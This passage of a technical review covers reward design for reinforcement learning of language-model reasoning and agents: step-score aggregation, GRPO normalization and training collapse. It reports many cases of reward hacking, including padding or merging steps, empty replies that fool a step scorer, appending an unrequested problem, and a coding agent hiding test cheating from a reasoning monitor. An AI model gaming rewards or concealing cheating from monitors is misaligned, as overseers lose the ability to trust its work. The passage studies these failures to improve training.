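These averages come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not show what happened later in training. The mixed reward's lead also comes mostly from AMC23, a set of competition problems on which it scored 82.5% and the other two each scored 60%. Without AMC23, the three averages are between 45.3% and 46.0%. However, the mixed reward also led by 2 to 4 points on two other base models. The evidence that the minimum is more stable than the sum is much stronger than the evidence that it produces a better model than verified answers do.

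### Three ways to exploit PURE's reward model

Cheng and colleagues found three ways in which models exploited the PRM, and only one came from summation.

- **Planning without solving.** This happened under summation, for the reason that the complex-number problem illustrates. In a trigonometry problem, the model listed seven steps that described what to do but never calculated anything.
- **Writing everything as one step.** This came from the baseline. In one version, the program subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. Two solutions with the same minimum then got different advantages, and the one with more steps lost more. The PRM recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines.
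- **Writing no solution.** Models that trained on PRM scores alone eventually produced replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and scores a step without knowing whether anything follows.

Using the minimum does not prevent empty solutions, since a solution with a single inoffensive step can have a high minimum. Trained with PURE and no verified answers, the 7-billion-parameter model began to fail this way around training step 270. Its process reward rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. Verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to keep training stable.

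*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a later survey, therefore overstates the benefit of using the minimum. It describes the minimum as preventing a model from writing "thinking" steps without solving the problem. That is true of the planning failure, but a model can also skip the thinking steps, which the minimum does not prevent.

Problems can still occur when answers are verified. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and kept the verified rewards. Up to step 360, incorrect solutions were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training was unaffected. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive solutions ended in the right answer, so the verifier accepted them. Rewards and accuracy dropped sharply at step 365.

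Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to these accepted solutions rather than to the doubled weight. The terminal reward was reinforcing repetition, and the PRM, whose training data contained no such text, did not penalize it. They tried giving repetitive solutions no reward, but the model switched to near-synonyms that their repetition test could not detect.

### Rules that depend on the number of steps

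Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, studied a PRM that writes out its judgments. It marks each step as correct or incorrect and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. They used it with GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, in groups of 16 solutions, and tried four ways of turning the judgments into a reward. Without safeguards, each one taught the model a different trick or the same trick for a different reason:

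| Reward | Missing safeguard | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Format check | To append a problem it could solve |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of correct steps | Penalty on step count | To split its work into more steps |
| Selective Advantage | Penalty on step count | To write more and more steps |
| Global Step-Reward | Penalty on step count | To put everything in one step |

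When the only reward was the PRM's verdict on the whole response, the model failed a problem about walking speed, then correctly did an unrequested multiplication of a matrix by a number, and received the full reward of 1. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and test accuracy later fell to nearly zero. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it stopped this. The trick did not depend on step scores, so using their sum, mean or minimum would not have prevented it.

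The share of correct steps is a mean, and the model exploited it by adding easy steps that diluted the effect of its errors. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, when it gave simple arithmetic separate steps. One incorrect step lowers the reward by 0.4/19, or about 0.021, in the 19-step solution and by about 0.010 in the 39-step one. The gain is tiny, but when all 16 solutions in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO magnifies that difference. This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four.

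Selective Advantage applies the verdict's advantage only to steps whose own mark agrees with the verdict. Training therefore raises the probability of steps marked correct in successful solutions and lowers the probability of steps marked incorrect in failed ones. The PRM missed more errors as solutions grew longer, so long failed solutions received very little penalty.

Global Step-Reward divides each step's mark by the number of steps, $K$, so a correct step earns $1/K$. Rahman and colleagues explain the collapse to one step by saying that a single step earns the full 1 while several steps earn diluted amounts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because $K$ correct steps still earn 1 between them. The program also subtracts the average step reward μ once for every step, and from the first step of a fully correct solution the total is

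$$\frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation. With μ = 0.2, a one-step solution gets 0.8/σ and a four-step solution only 0.2/σ. PURE's one-step solutions had the same cause. If the average step reward is negative, the subtraction favours longer solutions instead, as it did in the example at the end of the section on potential-based shaping.

Detailed step information helped somewhat. Selective Advantage averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict with its format check and 41.2% for Global Step-Reward. But the simple verdict came close without a rule for adding up step scores.

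### Later comparisons

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison of the mean and the minimum in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. A medical PRM scored each step, and the reward was either the mean or the minimum of these scores, with everything else unchanged.

With the mean, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Since the mean can never exceed 1, this confirms that bounding the total is not enough.

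The reward in this method also drops to zero if a response contains no readable answer. Fan and colleagues added this condition because a PRM can give high scores to reasoning that never reaches an answer, which is the weakness behind PURE's "Thank you" replies. The check is easy to run, but it only tests whether an answer exists, not whether it is right.

The choice of rule seems to matter less when the program centres the scores. *ExpRL* (2026) used a language model to score partial solutions against a reference solution and compared three ways of turning the scores into advantages. One measured each score relative to the final outcome, another used the change from step to step, and the third centred the scores within a rollout. All three performed broadly similarly on test problems. None of them simply adds up positive scores, so the result does not support using a plain sum.

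Another option is not to add across steps at all. In *RLAnything* (2026), step $i$ of a rollout earns

$$R_i = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{i,j},$$

where $O$ is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and each $S_{i,j}$ is one of $m$ judgments of that step, also +1 or −1. The program then compares step $i$ only with step $i$ of other rollouts for the same task. Writing more steps does not increase the reward of earlier ones.

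At the default λ = 1, a step that every judgment approves in a failed rollout gets 0, the same as a step that every judgment rejects in a successful one. Comparing steps at the same position is also questionable when rollouts have diverged, since the tenth step of one may be a search and the tenth step of another an answer. Rahman and colleagues call this an unsolved problem for methods like GRPO. Late in an episode, only the longest rollouts are left to compare.

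Averaging can also change the direction of an update after the advantages are calculated. A program may give every token in a batch equal weight, or average within each rollout first so that every rollout has equal weight. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) applied both methods to the same batches from an agent that uses tools. Over training steps 201 to 500, the average credit for tool calls was −0.017 with equal weight per token and +0.023 with equal weight per rollout. In 86% of those batches, the credit was positive with equal weight per rollout but negative with equal weight per token.

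Failed rollouts had more turns on average. Correct rollouts made up 25.2% of all rollouts but only 19.8% of the turns, so weighting by length gave the failures more influence. The agent would learn to use tools less even though nobody had changed the reward.

Agents in messier environments than mathematics also tend to pad their work with extra steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes web agents that earned a separate reward for each step and kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on the outcome reward plus process rewards with a fixed weight. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agent still called tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

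## How conflict makes training unstable

The video-editing agent's two rewards drifted apart gradually. Other training runs fail much more abruptly, and it is tempting to blame conflicting rewards for those failures too. Instability takes several forms:

- In an oscillation, the success rate keeps rising and falling without settling.
- In a stall, it stops improving although the agent could still reach a better policy.
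- In a late collapse, it improves for a long time, then drops sharply and does not recover.
- Results can also depend on the random seed, so that the same set-up works in one run and fails in the next.

A conflict may cause none of these. If the search bonus is 0.4, an agent can settle smoothly on policy B, with its reward rising throughout training. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a real case in *FrameThinker*. They trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting frames from them, and at first included a large reward for correct formatting. A request risked a formatting error, while an immediate guess reliably earned the format reward, so the model quickly learned to stop requesting frames.

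Training can also become unstable without a conflict. One run described below collapsed on a terminal reward alone, and another failed even though the gradients of its rewards were well aligned (see "Checking consistency before and during training"). The claim that conflict causes instability therefore needs separate evidence. The total reward helps distinguish unstable training from exploitation of a badly designed reward, in which the total rises while the success rate falls. If both fall, training is failing even by its own objective.

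### Updates that cancel or alternate

Suppose the search agent chooses policy A with probability $p$ and policy C otherwise. Its average total reward is

$$J = p\,(0.8 + 2b) + (1-p)(0.3 + 9b),$$

so raising $p$ changes the total at a rate of $0.5 - 7b$. The 0.5 comes from the terminal reward and the $-7b$ from the bonus. At $b = 0.07$ the two nearly cancel and leave 0.01, or 2% of what the terminal reward alone would provide. Policy A is still the best, but with the same step size the agent needs about 50 times as many updates to learn it. On a training curve, this would look like a stall.

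The noise remains when the signal cancels. In groups of 16 rollouts, eight from each policy, C gets the higher average reward less than 1% of the time with the terminal reward alone, but about 37% of the time with the bonus at 0.07. At this bonus, the updates alternate between favouring A and favouring C, so two runs with different seeds can spend a long time at quite different success rates.

Conflict between intermediate and terminal rewards makes training oscillate only if the gradient estimates are noisy, the steps are too large, or the objective changes between updates. If the rewards and their weights are fixed, a small enough step along the exact gradient raises the weighted total, so training cannot go back and forth.

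Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, change the objective during training. After 50 updates on the outcome reward alone, they draw a random weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group of rollouts, then multiply the outcome reward by $w$ and the process reward by $1-w$. If the search agent trained like this with a process reward of 0.1 per search, weights below 0.25 would favour policy B, weights from 0.25 to 0.58 would favour C, and higher weights would favour A.

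Their process rewards come from checks such as whether a citation matches its source or a calculation is right, so they are less likely to conflict with the outcome. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, their 4-billion-parameter model answered 60.2% correctly, compared with 57.7% for ordinary GRPO. Random weights therefore do not ruin training by themselves, but the experiment did not test their effect when the rewards conflict.

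### The policy cliff

Raising the search bonus from 0.07 to 0.08 changes the best policy from A to C. The highest achievable total reward rises only from 0.94 to 1.02, but the best policy's success rate falls from 80% to 30%.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes such jumps in general. It assumes a process that never ends, a discount factor below 1, and continuous rewards and transitions on compact sets of states and actions (roughly, sets that are bounded and include their limits). A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length automatically meets the continuity and compactness conditions because it has finitely many states and actions.

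Under these assumptions, the value of the best policy is stable. If no single reward changes by more than δ, no optimal action value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy is also stable if each state has a single best action that remains the single best under all nearby rewards. But if two or more actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make any one of them the only best action.

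Xu proves this by construction, adding a small ε to the value of one tied action and then working backwards to the rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the old ones by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, but the best policy changes. If the agent had been choosing evenly among $m$ tied actions, a fraction $(m-1)/m$ of its probability moves to the favored action at once.

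The theorem requires an exact tie, which in the search example occurs at $b = 1/14$, or about 0.0714. Without a tie, a change has no effect if it is small enough compared with the gap between the policies, as in the earlier condition on size, so even a small change can matter near a tie.

The theorem describes which policies are optimal, but a training run moves to a new optimum gradually. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability $p = 0.99$ when the designer raises the bonus to 0.08. Under plain gradient ascent, $p$ then falls at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is tiny while $p$ is close to 1. It takes about three and a half times as long to fall from 0.99 to 0.90 as from 0.90 to 0.10. The success rate therefore falls slowly from 79.5% to 75%, then quickly to 35%. This looks like a collapse late in training, although the earlier change to the bonus caused it.

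Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, a reward for choosing actions more randomly, removes the cliff. With weight α on the entropy, the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. The share of probability that a change in reward can move is then at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

This limit is useful only if α is fairly large. For α = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and a change of 0.01, the formula gives 500, and a share of probability can never exceed 1 anyway. The search example has the same problem if we treat A and C as two actions in a single choice:

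| Entropy weight α | Success rate at $b = 0.07$ | Success rate at $b = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 80% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 48% |

Two of the experiments below used entropy weights of 0.001 and 0.01. A weight of 0.1 smooths out the cliff, but at $b = 0.07$ it lowers the agent's success rate by 24 percentage points.

For practical evidence, Xu reinterprets other researchers' experiments. In one, a coding agent that had been cheating on its tests lost reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent then passed tests honestly somewhat more often, but when it cheated, its reasoning no longer revealed it. Xu sees this as a jump between policies but acknowledges that nobody knows how large the change in reward was. The experiment is therefore a weak test of a theorem about arbitrarily small changes.

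Ties can also be useful to a designer. If the reward depends only on the answer, short and long correct solutions tie, and a small length penalty can break the tie in favour of the short ones. Xu's example is a penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which a solution misses its target length. This is small per token, but a solution that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3.

### How normalization enlarges a small bonus

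The calculations so far used average rewards. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group, which can create a conflict even when the averages have none.

Let rollout $i$ receive $r_i = T_i + \lambda I_i$, where $T_i$ is its terminal reward, $I_i$ its total intermediate reward and λ a weight. If every rollout in the group has the same terminal reward, subtracting the mean removes $T_i$, and λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

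$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(I_i - \bar I)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(I)} = \frac{I_i - \bar I}{\mathrm{std}(I)}.$$

The weight λ cancels out. In practice, programs add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the exact denominator is $\mathrm{std}(I) + \varepsilon/\lambda$. But if ε is one millionth and λ·std(*I*) is 0.0005, the intermediate reward still has 99.8% of the influence it would have without ε.

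Suppose the questions are easy, so that policy A answers 99% of them correctly and policy C 95%, and each search earns a bonus of just 0.001. The average totals are 0.992 for A and 0.959 for C, so A is better by either measure. Now take a group with eight rollouts of each. In 61% of such groups all 16 succeed, and the bonus alone sets the advantages: +1 for each C rollout and −1 for each A rollout. In the remaining groups the failures mostly count against C, but not by enough to make up for this. Averaged over all outcomes, the advantages are as follows:

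| How the program computes the advantage | A's average minus C's |
|---|---|
| GRPO, terminal reward only | +0.15 |
| GRPO, with the bonus | −1.09 |
| With the bonus, no division by the standard deviation | +0.03 |
| Separate normalization, equal weights | −1.85 |
| Separate normalization, weight of 0.01 on the bonus | +0.13 |

With GRPO, the bonus makes training favour C, which has lower terminal and total rewards. The problem grows as the agent improves. If each rollout has an 80% chance of success, 3% of groups of 16 consist entirely of successes. This rises to 44% at a 95% success rate and 85% at 99%. A bonus that had little effect midway through training can therefore determine most updates near the end, which is one way a late collapse could begin.

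Xu and colleagues derive the same cancellation and present it as a benefit because, when all the answers in a group are right, the process reward can still favour the rollouts with better-supported steps. The cancellation helps only if the intermediate reward favours the better rollouts among those with the same outcome.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO's normalization gives the same advantages to groups with different rewards. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two rollouts. Whether the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, the advantages are always −0.71 and +0.71. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation; the population standard deviation would give −1 and +1.) So when one rollout earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both.

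GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the results, with optional weights. A final normalization across the whole batch keeps the updates from growing as the number of rewards increases. With totals of 0 and 2, the advantages before that final step are −1.41 and +1.41.

Liu and colleagues also give an example with three rollouts, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Each rollout's total is 1, so GRPO gets no learning signal. GDPO produces non-zero advantages for each reward, but the two sets are opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero. Separate normalization cannot resolve a direct conflict between two rewards, so the designer has to resolve it through the weights.

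In experiments on a tool-calling task with rewards for correct calls and correct format, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached higher values of both rewards with GDPO than with GRPO, in the median of five runs. GRPO without the division matched the gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward. On mathematics, with one reward for correctness and another for keeping within a length limit, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. Models trained with GDPO were up to 6.3 percentage points more accurate on AIME competition problems than those trained with GRPO.

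Both mathematics runs had the same two partly competing rewards, but only one run declined, so competition between the rewards was not enough to cause the decline. How the program combined the rewards also mattered, although GDPO's batch normalization was another difference between the runs.

Other developers have adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it for a search agent. The table above shows that the method needs a carefully chosen weight. Separate normalization gives even a trivial bonus the same spread as the terminal reward in every group where both vary, so with equal weights it would have made the search agent's problem worse.

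### A step scorer outside its training data

A learned step scorer can agree with the terminal reward at the start of training and conflict with it later, even if the scorer itself doesn't change. The scorer was trained on solutions from an earlier model. As the policy changes, its outputs look less like those solutions, and the scorer's errors on them can be large. Training also reinforces the outputs that the scorer rates too highly, because they receive the most reward. Once a few rollouts in a group contain such an output, the policy produces more of them, and the increase can be very fast.

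PURE's collapse within a few steps only partly fits this description, because the verifier had also accepted the repetitive solutions. Freezing the scorer keeps its scoring from changing during training, but does not make it accurate on new kinds of output. A direct test would be to retrain the scorer on recent rollouts in one run, leave it frozen in another, and compare when each fails.

### The bonus for extra turns in FrameThinker

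He et al. wanted their video model to examine more of a video before answering, so they tried a bonus of 0.2 for each turn before the answer, up to a total of 0.6. In one version, the model received the bonus regardless of its answer. The average number of turns rose above three, then dropped abruptly around training step 270. The model's written reasoning shrank to a copy of its next action, and its answers became random.

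Training also collapsed in a gated version, in which only a correct answer earned the bonus. The collapse was similar but came sooner, around step 170.

If conflict were the whole explanation, gating should have helped, but the gated run failed first. Suppose an immediate answer is right 60% of the time. Without gating, taking three extra turns earns more on average even if accuracy falls to 1%, since 0.01 + 0.6 is more than 0.6. With gating, a correct answer after three extra turns earns 1.6, so the extra turns earn more on average only if accuracy stays above 37.5%. Gating therefore removes most of the conflict, though not all. He and colleagues appear to have run each version once, so the difference of 100 steps could be chance, but the order of the collapses still doesn't support the idea that more conflict means an earlier failure.

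Conflict between the rewards is a weaker explanation for how the model behaved after the collapse. A model that had learned to exploit the bonus would have kept taking three extra turns. This model took fewer turns and answered at random, so it lost both rewards. The bonus may have pushed the model into long rollouts where training was fragile, but it did not favour the policy that the model collapsed to. He et al. partly attribute the collapse to noisy updates and the difficulty of assigning credit over many turns.

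Two other versions of the reward help narrow down the cause. In one, the model received 0.2 if it asked for the frame number at a given time at least once, whether or not its answer was correct. It ended up repeating the same request and reasoning in circles. He and colleagues describe this as exploiting the reward, but under the rule they state, only the first request counted, so repeating it added no reward. In the other version, the model received a bonus for using each type of action, but only if its answer was correct. They report no such collapse in this case. Both this version and the unstable gated one gave a bonus only for correct answers, but only the unstable one rewarded additional turns. This suggests that the pressure toward longer rollouts was a cause of the instability, though the bonuses also differed in size and in how often the model received them.

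### Collapse without a conflict

The clearest counterexample comes from Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*. A 3-billion-parameter model read up to a few documents and answered HotpotQA questions. The only reward came at the end. It was the F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, or −2 if the response broke the required format. Dou compared this with a version that added a reward for each document, based on how much more probable the document made the correct answer according to a frozen copy of the model:

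| Training step | F1, terminal reward only | Format errors | F1, with document rewards | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

With only the terminal reward, every rollout eventually received −2. All the advantages were then zero, so the model had no reward signal to help it recover. Dou calls this zero-advantage lock-in. It explains why the model stayed collapsed, but not what caused the collapse. Between steps 50 and 100, the reward still favoured correct formatting, since many rollouts followed the format and scored far better than those that did not.

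The group size may partly explain the instability. Dou's hardware allowed only two rollouts per group, and with two rollouts GRPO turns any difference in reward, however small, into the same pair of advantages. An answer that scores 0.51 when the other scores 0.50 gets the same advantage as a perfect answer paired with a useless one. Dou did not test larger groups.

Intermediate rewards prevented a collapse in this experiment, but they may have caused a milder problem later. Their weight rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 during training. After step 100, the average terminal reward, including format penalties, fell from 0.344 to 0.272, and exact matches fell from 24.2% to 15.0%, even though F1 kept improving. Dou suggests that the model was recalling more partial answers at the expense of exact ones. A growing conflict between the intermediate and terminal rewards would produce the same pattern,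 and a run with the weight fixed at 0.1 could help distinguish the two explanations.

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a more gradual route to collapse, which they call the echo trap. They trained small language models on simple games, including a gambling task, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and Frozen Lake (crossing slippery ice). The models reasoned in varied ways early in training, but later they repeated a few fixed phrases and their performance fell. This can happen even with a single reward signal, because training reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come with a reward. The model then produces more of that reasoning, and each new batch of rollouts is less varied than the last.

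Warning signs often appeared well before training failed. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On the gambling task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, while the average reward kept rising until step 120. The size of the gradient spiked at step 170, after which recovery was unlikely.

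Wang and colleagues made training more stable by using only the prompts where rewards varied the most. When they kept the top 75% of prompts, PPO on Frozen Lake stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and when they kept the top half, it did not collapse. Training succeeded without this filtering on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model did well from the start.

A follow-up, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a failure that a common warning sign misses. Researchers often monitor entropy, or how varied a model's outputs are. But a model can give many different responses to each prompt that would suit any other prompt equally well. The variety of its reasoning $Z$ splits into two parts:

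$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The variety in an agent's reasoning has two parts. The first is the mutual information between the prompt and the reasoning, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. The second is the variety within a single prompt, which entropy monitors usually track. The mutual information can fall to zero while the variety within a prompt stays high, which the paper calls template collapse. Across the experiments, an estimate of the mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while measures of entropy had slightly negative correlations.

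*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to the non-reward terms in the training objective, which are usually an entropy bonus and a penalty for diverging from a reference model. When the researchers sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied, the reward's contribution to the gradient shrank as the variation did, but the other terms' contribution stayed the same size. On prompts where every rollout earned about the same reward, most of the update therefore came from these other terms, which do not depend on whether the reasoning fits the prompt.

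Both this account and the normalization problem start with rollouts that all have the same outcome. The terminal reward then gives the update no direction, so whatever else still varies determines it. If the reward includes a bonus, GRPO scales it up to full size. Otherwise, the entropy bonus and the penalty remain. Dropping prompts with little variation in reward would help in either case, at least if the bonus is small, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

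### Three problems with long rollouts

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of instability in how training programs handle rollouts with many turns, and conflicting rewards are not among them.

One source of instability is a mismatch of context. To save space, the agent may work from a shortened history during a rollout, while the training program recomputes its probabilities from the full history. If an action's probability is 0.5 given the short history and 0.8 given the full one, the ratio between them is 1.6 before any learning has happened. PPO's 20% limit then blocks the update if the action did well. If the action did badly, the limit does not apply and the update is 1.6 times as strong, so the agent learns more from its failures than from its successes.

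Another is credit assignment. Suppose an agent has reached a poor position from which it succeeds 20% of the time, while the average rollout succeeds 50% of the time. A good turn that raises its chances to 30% still gets an average advantage of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so updating on that turn makes it less likely. Li and colleagues call this a reversed update. It looks like a conflict between two rewards, although there is only one. The problem is less serious than it sounds because every action in that position receives the same deduction of 0.3 for the position itself, which averages out of the gradient as a baseline does. The deduction still adds noise, which can be harmful when there are few rollouts.

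The last source is policy drift. Short rollouts finish first, and training on them changes the policy while longer rollouts are still running under the old one. Limiting the change in each token's probability does not correct for this. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, every token is well within the limit, but the whole rollout has become about 21,000 times more likely.

Li and colleagues' method trains on the last turn first and works backwards, comparing different actions from the same position. They report gains of 21.5% over methods that assign credit to whole rollouts and 10.8% over methods that assign it to turns. These gains reflect the combined effect of addressing all three problems, so they do not measure how much instability each one caused.

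All three problems get worse as rollouts get longer. Any bonus for additional steps can therefore destabilize training by lengthening rollouts, even if it never conflicts with the terminal reward. This plausibly explains the gated FrameThinker run and the ASTRA agents trained on recall. It does not explain why ASTRA's training also collapsed under the precision reward, which discouraged tool calls. ASTRA's controlled comparison is the best evidence here that the choice of reward can determine whether a run is stable, but changing the reward also changed rollout length and how much the rewards varied.

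### An experiment that could isolate conflict

To show that conflict itself causes instability, an experiment would have to change whether the rewards agree and keep everything else about them the same. One way is to start with an intermediate reward that tends to be higher in successful rollouts, and to train on four versions of the reward:

| Version | Intermediate reward for rollout $i$ |
|---|---|
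| Terminal only | None |
| Agreeing | $I_i$ |
| Shuffled | The same values, assigned at random within the group |
| Conflicting | $2\bar I - I_i$ |

The last formula reflects each value around the group's average $\bar I$, so the rollouts that had the highest intermediate reward now have the lowest. Within each group that the program scores, the intermediate rewards have the same average and spread in all of the last three versions. The shuffled version shows how much damage noise does by itself.

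Every rollout should have the same number of turns, so that rollout length doesn't differ between versions. The program should use the same context for rollouts and training, and wait for all rollouts to finish before each update. The researchers should normalize the terminal and intermediate rewards separately, with fixed weights, then repeat the experiment with ordinary GRPO to measure what joint normalization adds. Because the timing of a collapse can vary by chance, they should run each version with many random seeds. They should also define a collapse in advance, for instance as a fall below half of the best success rate that lasts 100 updates.

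If conflict causes instability, the conflicting version should oscillate or collapse more often than the shuffled one, and should do so increasingly often as the weight on the intermediate reward increases. If the success rate instead declines smoothly while the total reward rises, the agent has learned the behaviour that the conflicting reward reinforces.

In a second test, researchers could resume training from a checkpoint saved just before a collapse, several times with the conflicting intermediate reward and several times with no intermediate reward. If only the runs with the conflicting reward collapsed, that reward would be necessary for the collapse at that point. Repeating the test with the shuffled reward would show whether the conflict caused the collapse or whether any noisy reward of that size would have caused it.

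## Which reward to trust when they disagree

An experiment like that treats the terminal reward as the standard and tests whether the intermediate rewards agree with it. Most work on intermediate rewards makes the same assumption. But the terminal reward is also a measurement, and an agent can earn it without achieving the final objective.

Sometimes the agent is just lucky. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 70% right, and one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. GRPO with a terminal reward reinforces the reasoning before a lucky guess as strongly as sound reasoning that led to the same answer. Over many rollouts, sound reasoning still earns more because it succeeds more often, so luck mostly adds noise. (For a count of correct answers with flawed reasoning, see "Ways of combining the two rewards".)

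A flaw in the verifier does more damage because the agent can exploit it every time. In one PURE run, training collapsed soon after the verifier began accepting long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer.

### The case for outcomes alone

Some developers accept these faults because they consider step scores even less reliable. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using a PRM. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates training. These objections apply to learned step scores, and DeepSeek kept its simple format reward.

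In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to customer-service agents. Their agent looks up and changes records in a database while talking to a user simulated by another language model. It receives 1 if it completes the task according to its instructions and 0 otherwise. Well-formed tool calls earn nothing extra, so the agent can't collect reward for correct syntax alone. Zhao and colleagues also worry that complicated rewards discourage an agent from trying things out.

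The terminal reward used by Zhao and colleagues, however, leaves out part of the objective. The training tasks came from a benchmark that originally also required the agent to tell the user certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. They dropped this requirement because they found that it kept the model from learning the right tool calls. An agent could then update the database correctly, never answer the user's question and still receive a reward of 1. A step score that penalised the missing answer would be right to disagree with the terminal reward.

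### Higher success, worse steps

Even a terminal reward that measures success correctly can leave individual steps worse than before training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO and a terminal reward. The agent had up to ten turns. In each, it submitted a complete program, saw the unit test results and could revise its work. During training, the trajectory reward rose by 0.331 and the step reward fell by 0.097.

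The trajectory reward measures how well the agent does over whole rollouts. The step reward, which was not used in training, measures how good the agent's next action is in a fixed set of situations. Zhu and colleagues took 512 situations from the untrained model's rollouts on held-out problems. At each checkpoint, they sampled eight next actions in every situation and scored each program by the share of unit tests it passed.

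The decline may be a fault or part of a better plan. The step score is calculated as if each program were the final one, but an agent with ten turns can recover from a poor first draft. Suppose each program from one model has a 20% chance of passing all the tests. A second model's first program has only a 5% chance, but the model uses the test results well, so each later program has a 25% chance. The second model solves more problems than the first with ten turns (93% versus 89%) but fewer with two (29% versus 36%).

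The trained agent seems better at repairing mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues damaged a program and let each model continue from there, the trained model eventually succeeded 38.5% of the time and the untrained one 22.9%. The trained model's next action was also better in 67.3% of these situations. In situations where they had not damaged the program, its next action was better only 46.8% of the time. Half of these situations came from each model's rollouts, so the decline is less likely to be just a result of testing the trained model in situations it would rarely reach.

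The step reward also tended to fall in the grid game FrozenLake. Each score is the exact value of a move if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, so a low score is harder to explain as preparation for later moves. But the scores use a discount factor of 0.95, so a move that the agent has to undo loses about 10% of the value. The terminal reward doesn't penalize such a detour if the agent arrives within 70 turns, which explains part of the disagreement between the two rewards.

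To see whether success required worse steps, it helps to look at a second training method, BudgetMix. It keeps the terminal reward but varies the turn limit at random between 10% and 100% of the usual number, and tells the model what the limit is. On the programming problems, the three models solved the following shares in at least one of eight attempts:

| Turn limit, as a share of ten turns | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
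|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| 75% | 47.3% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

With BudgetMix, the step reward stayed steady or rose slightly, and the agent did no worse with all ten turns, so the better plan did not require the decline. Ordinary training allowed the decline because the terminal reward was the same for early and late success. The decline does little harm if extra turns use few resources, but it is a real fault if they use many or if the agent can take actions it can't undo, such as deleting records.

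Accurate step rewards can also help. On FrozenLake, training with the exact value of each move improved performance under tight turn limits. But on a tool-calling benchmark where nobody can compute such values, two methods that give denser credit performed much like GRPO under the same limits. Zhu and colleagues also tried a strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge of individual steps, but its rewards were not consistently good across tasks. These results support DeepSeek's objection, since the step reward was most reliable in a toy task whose solution a program can calculate.

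### Judging the process instead

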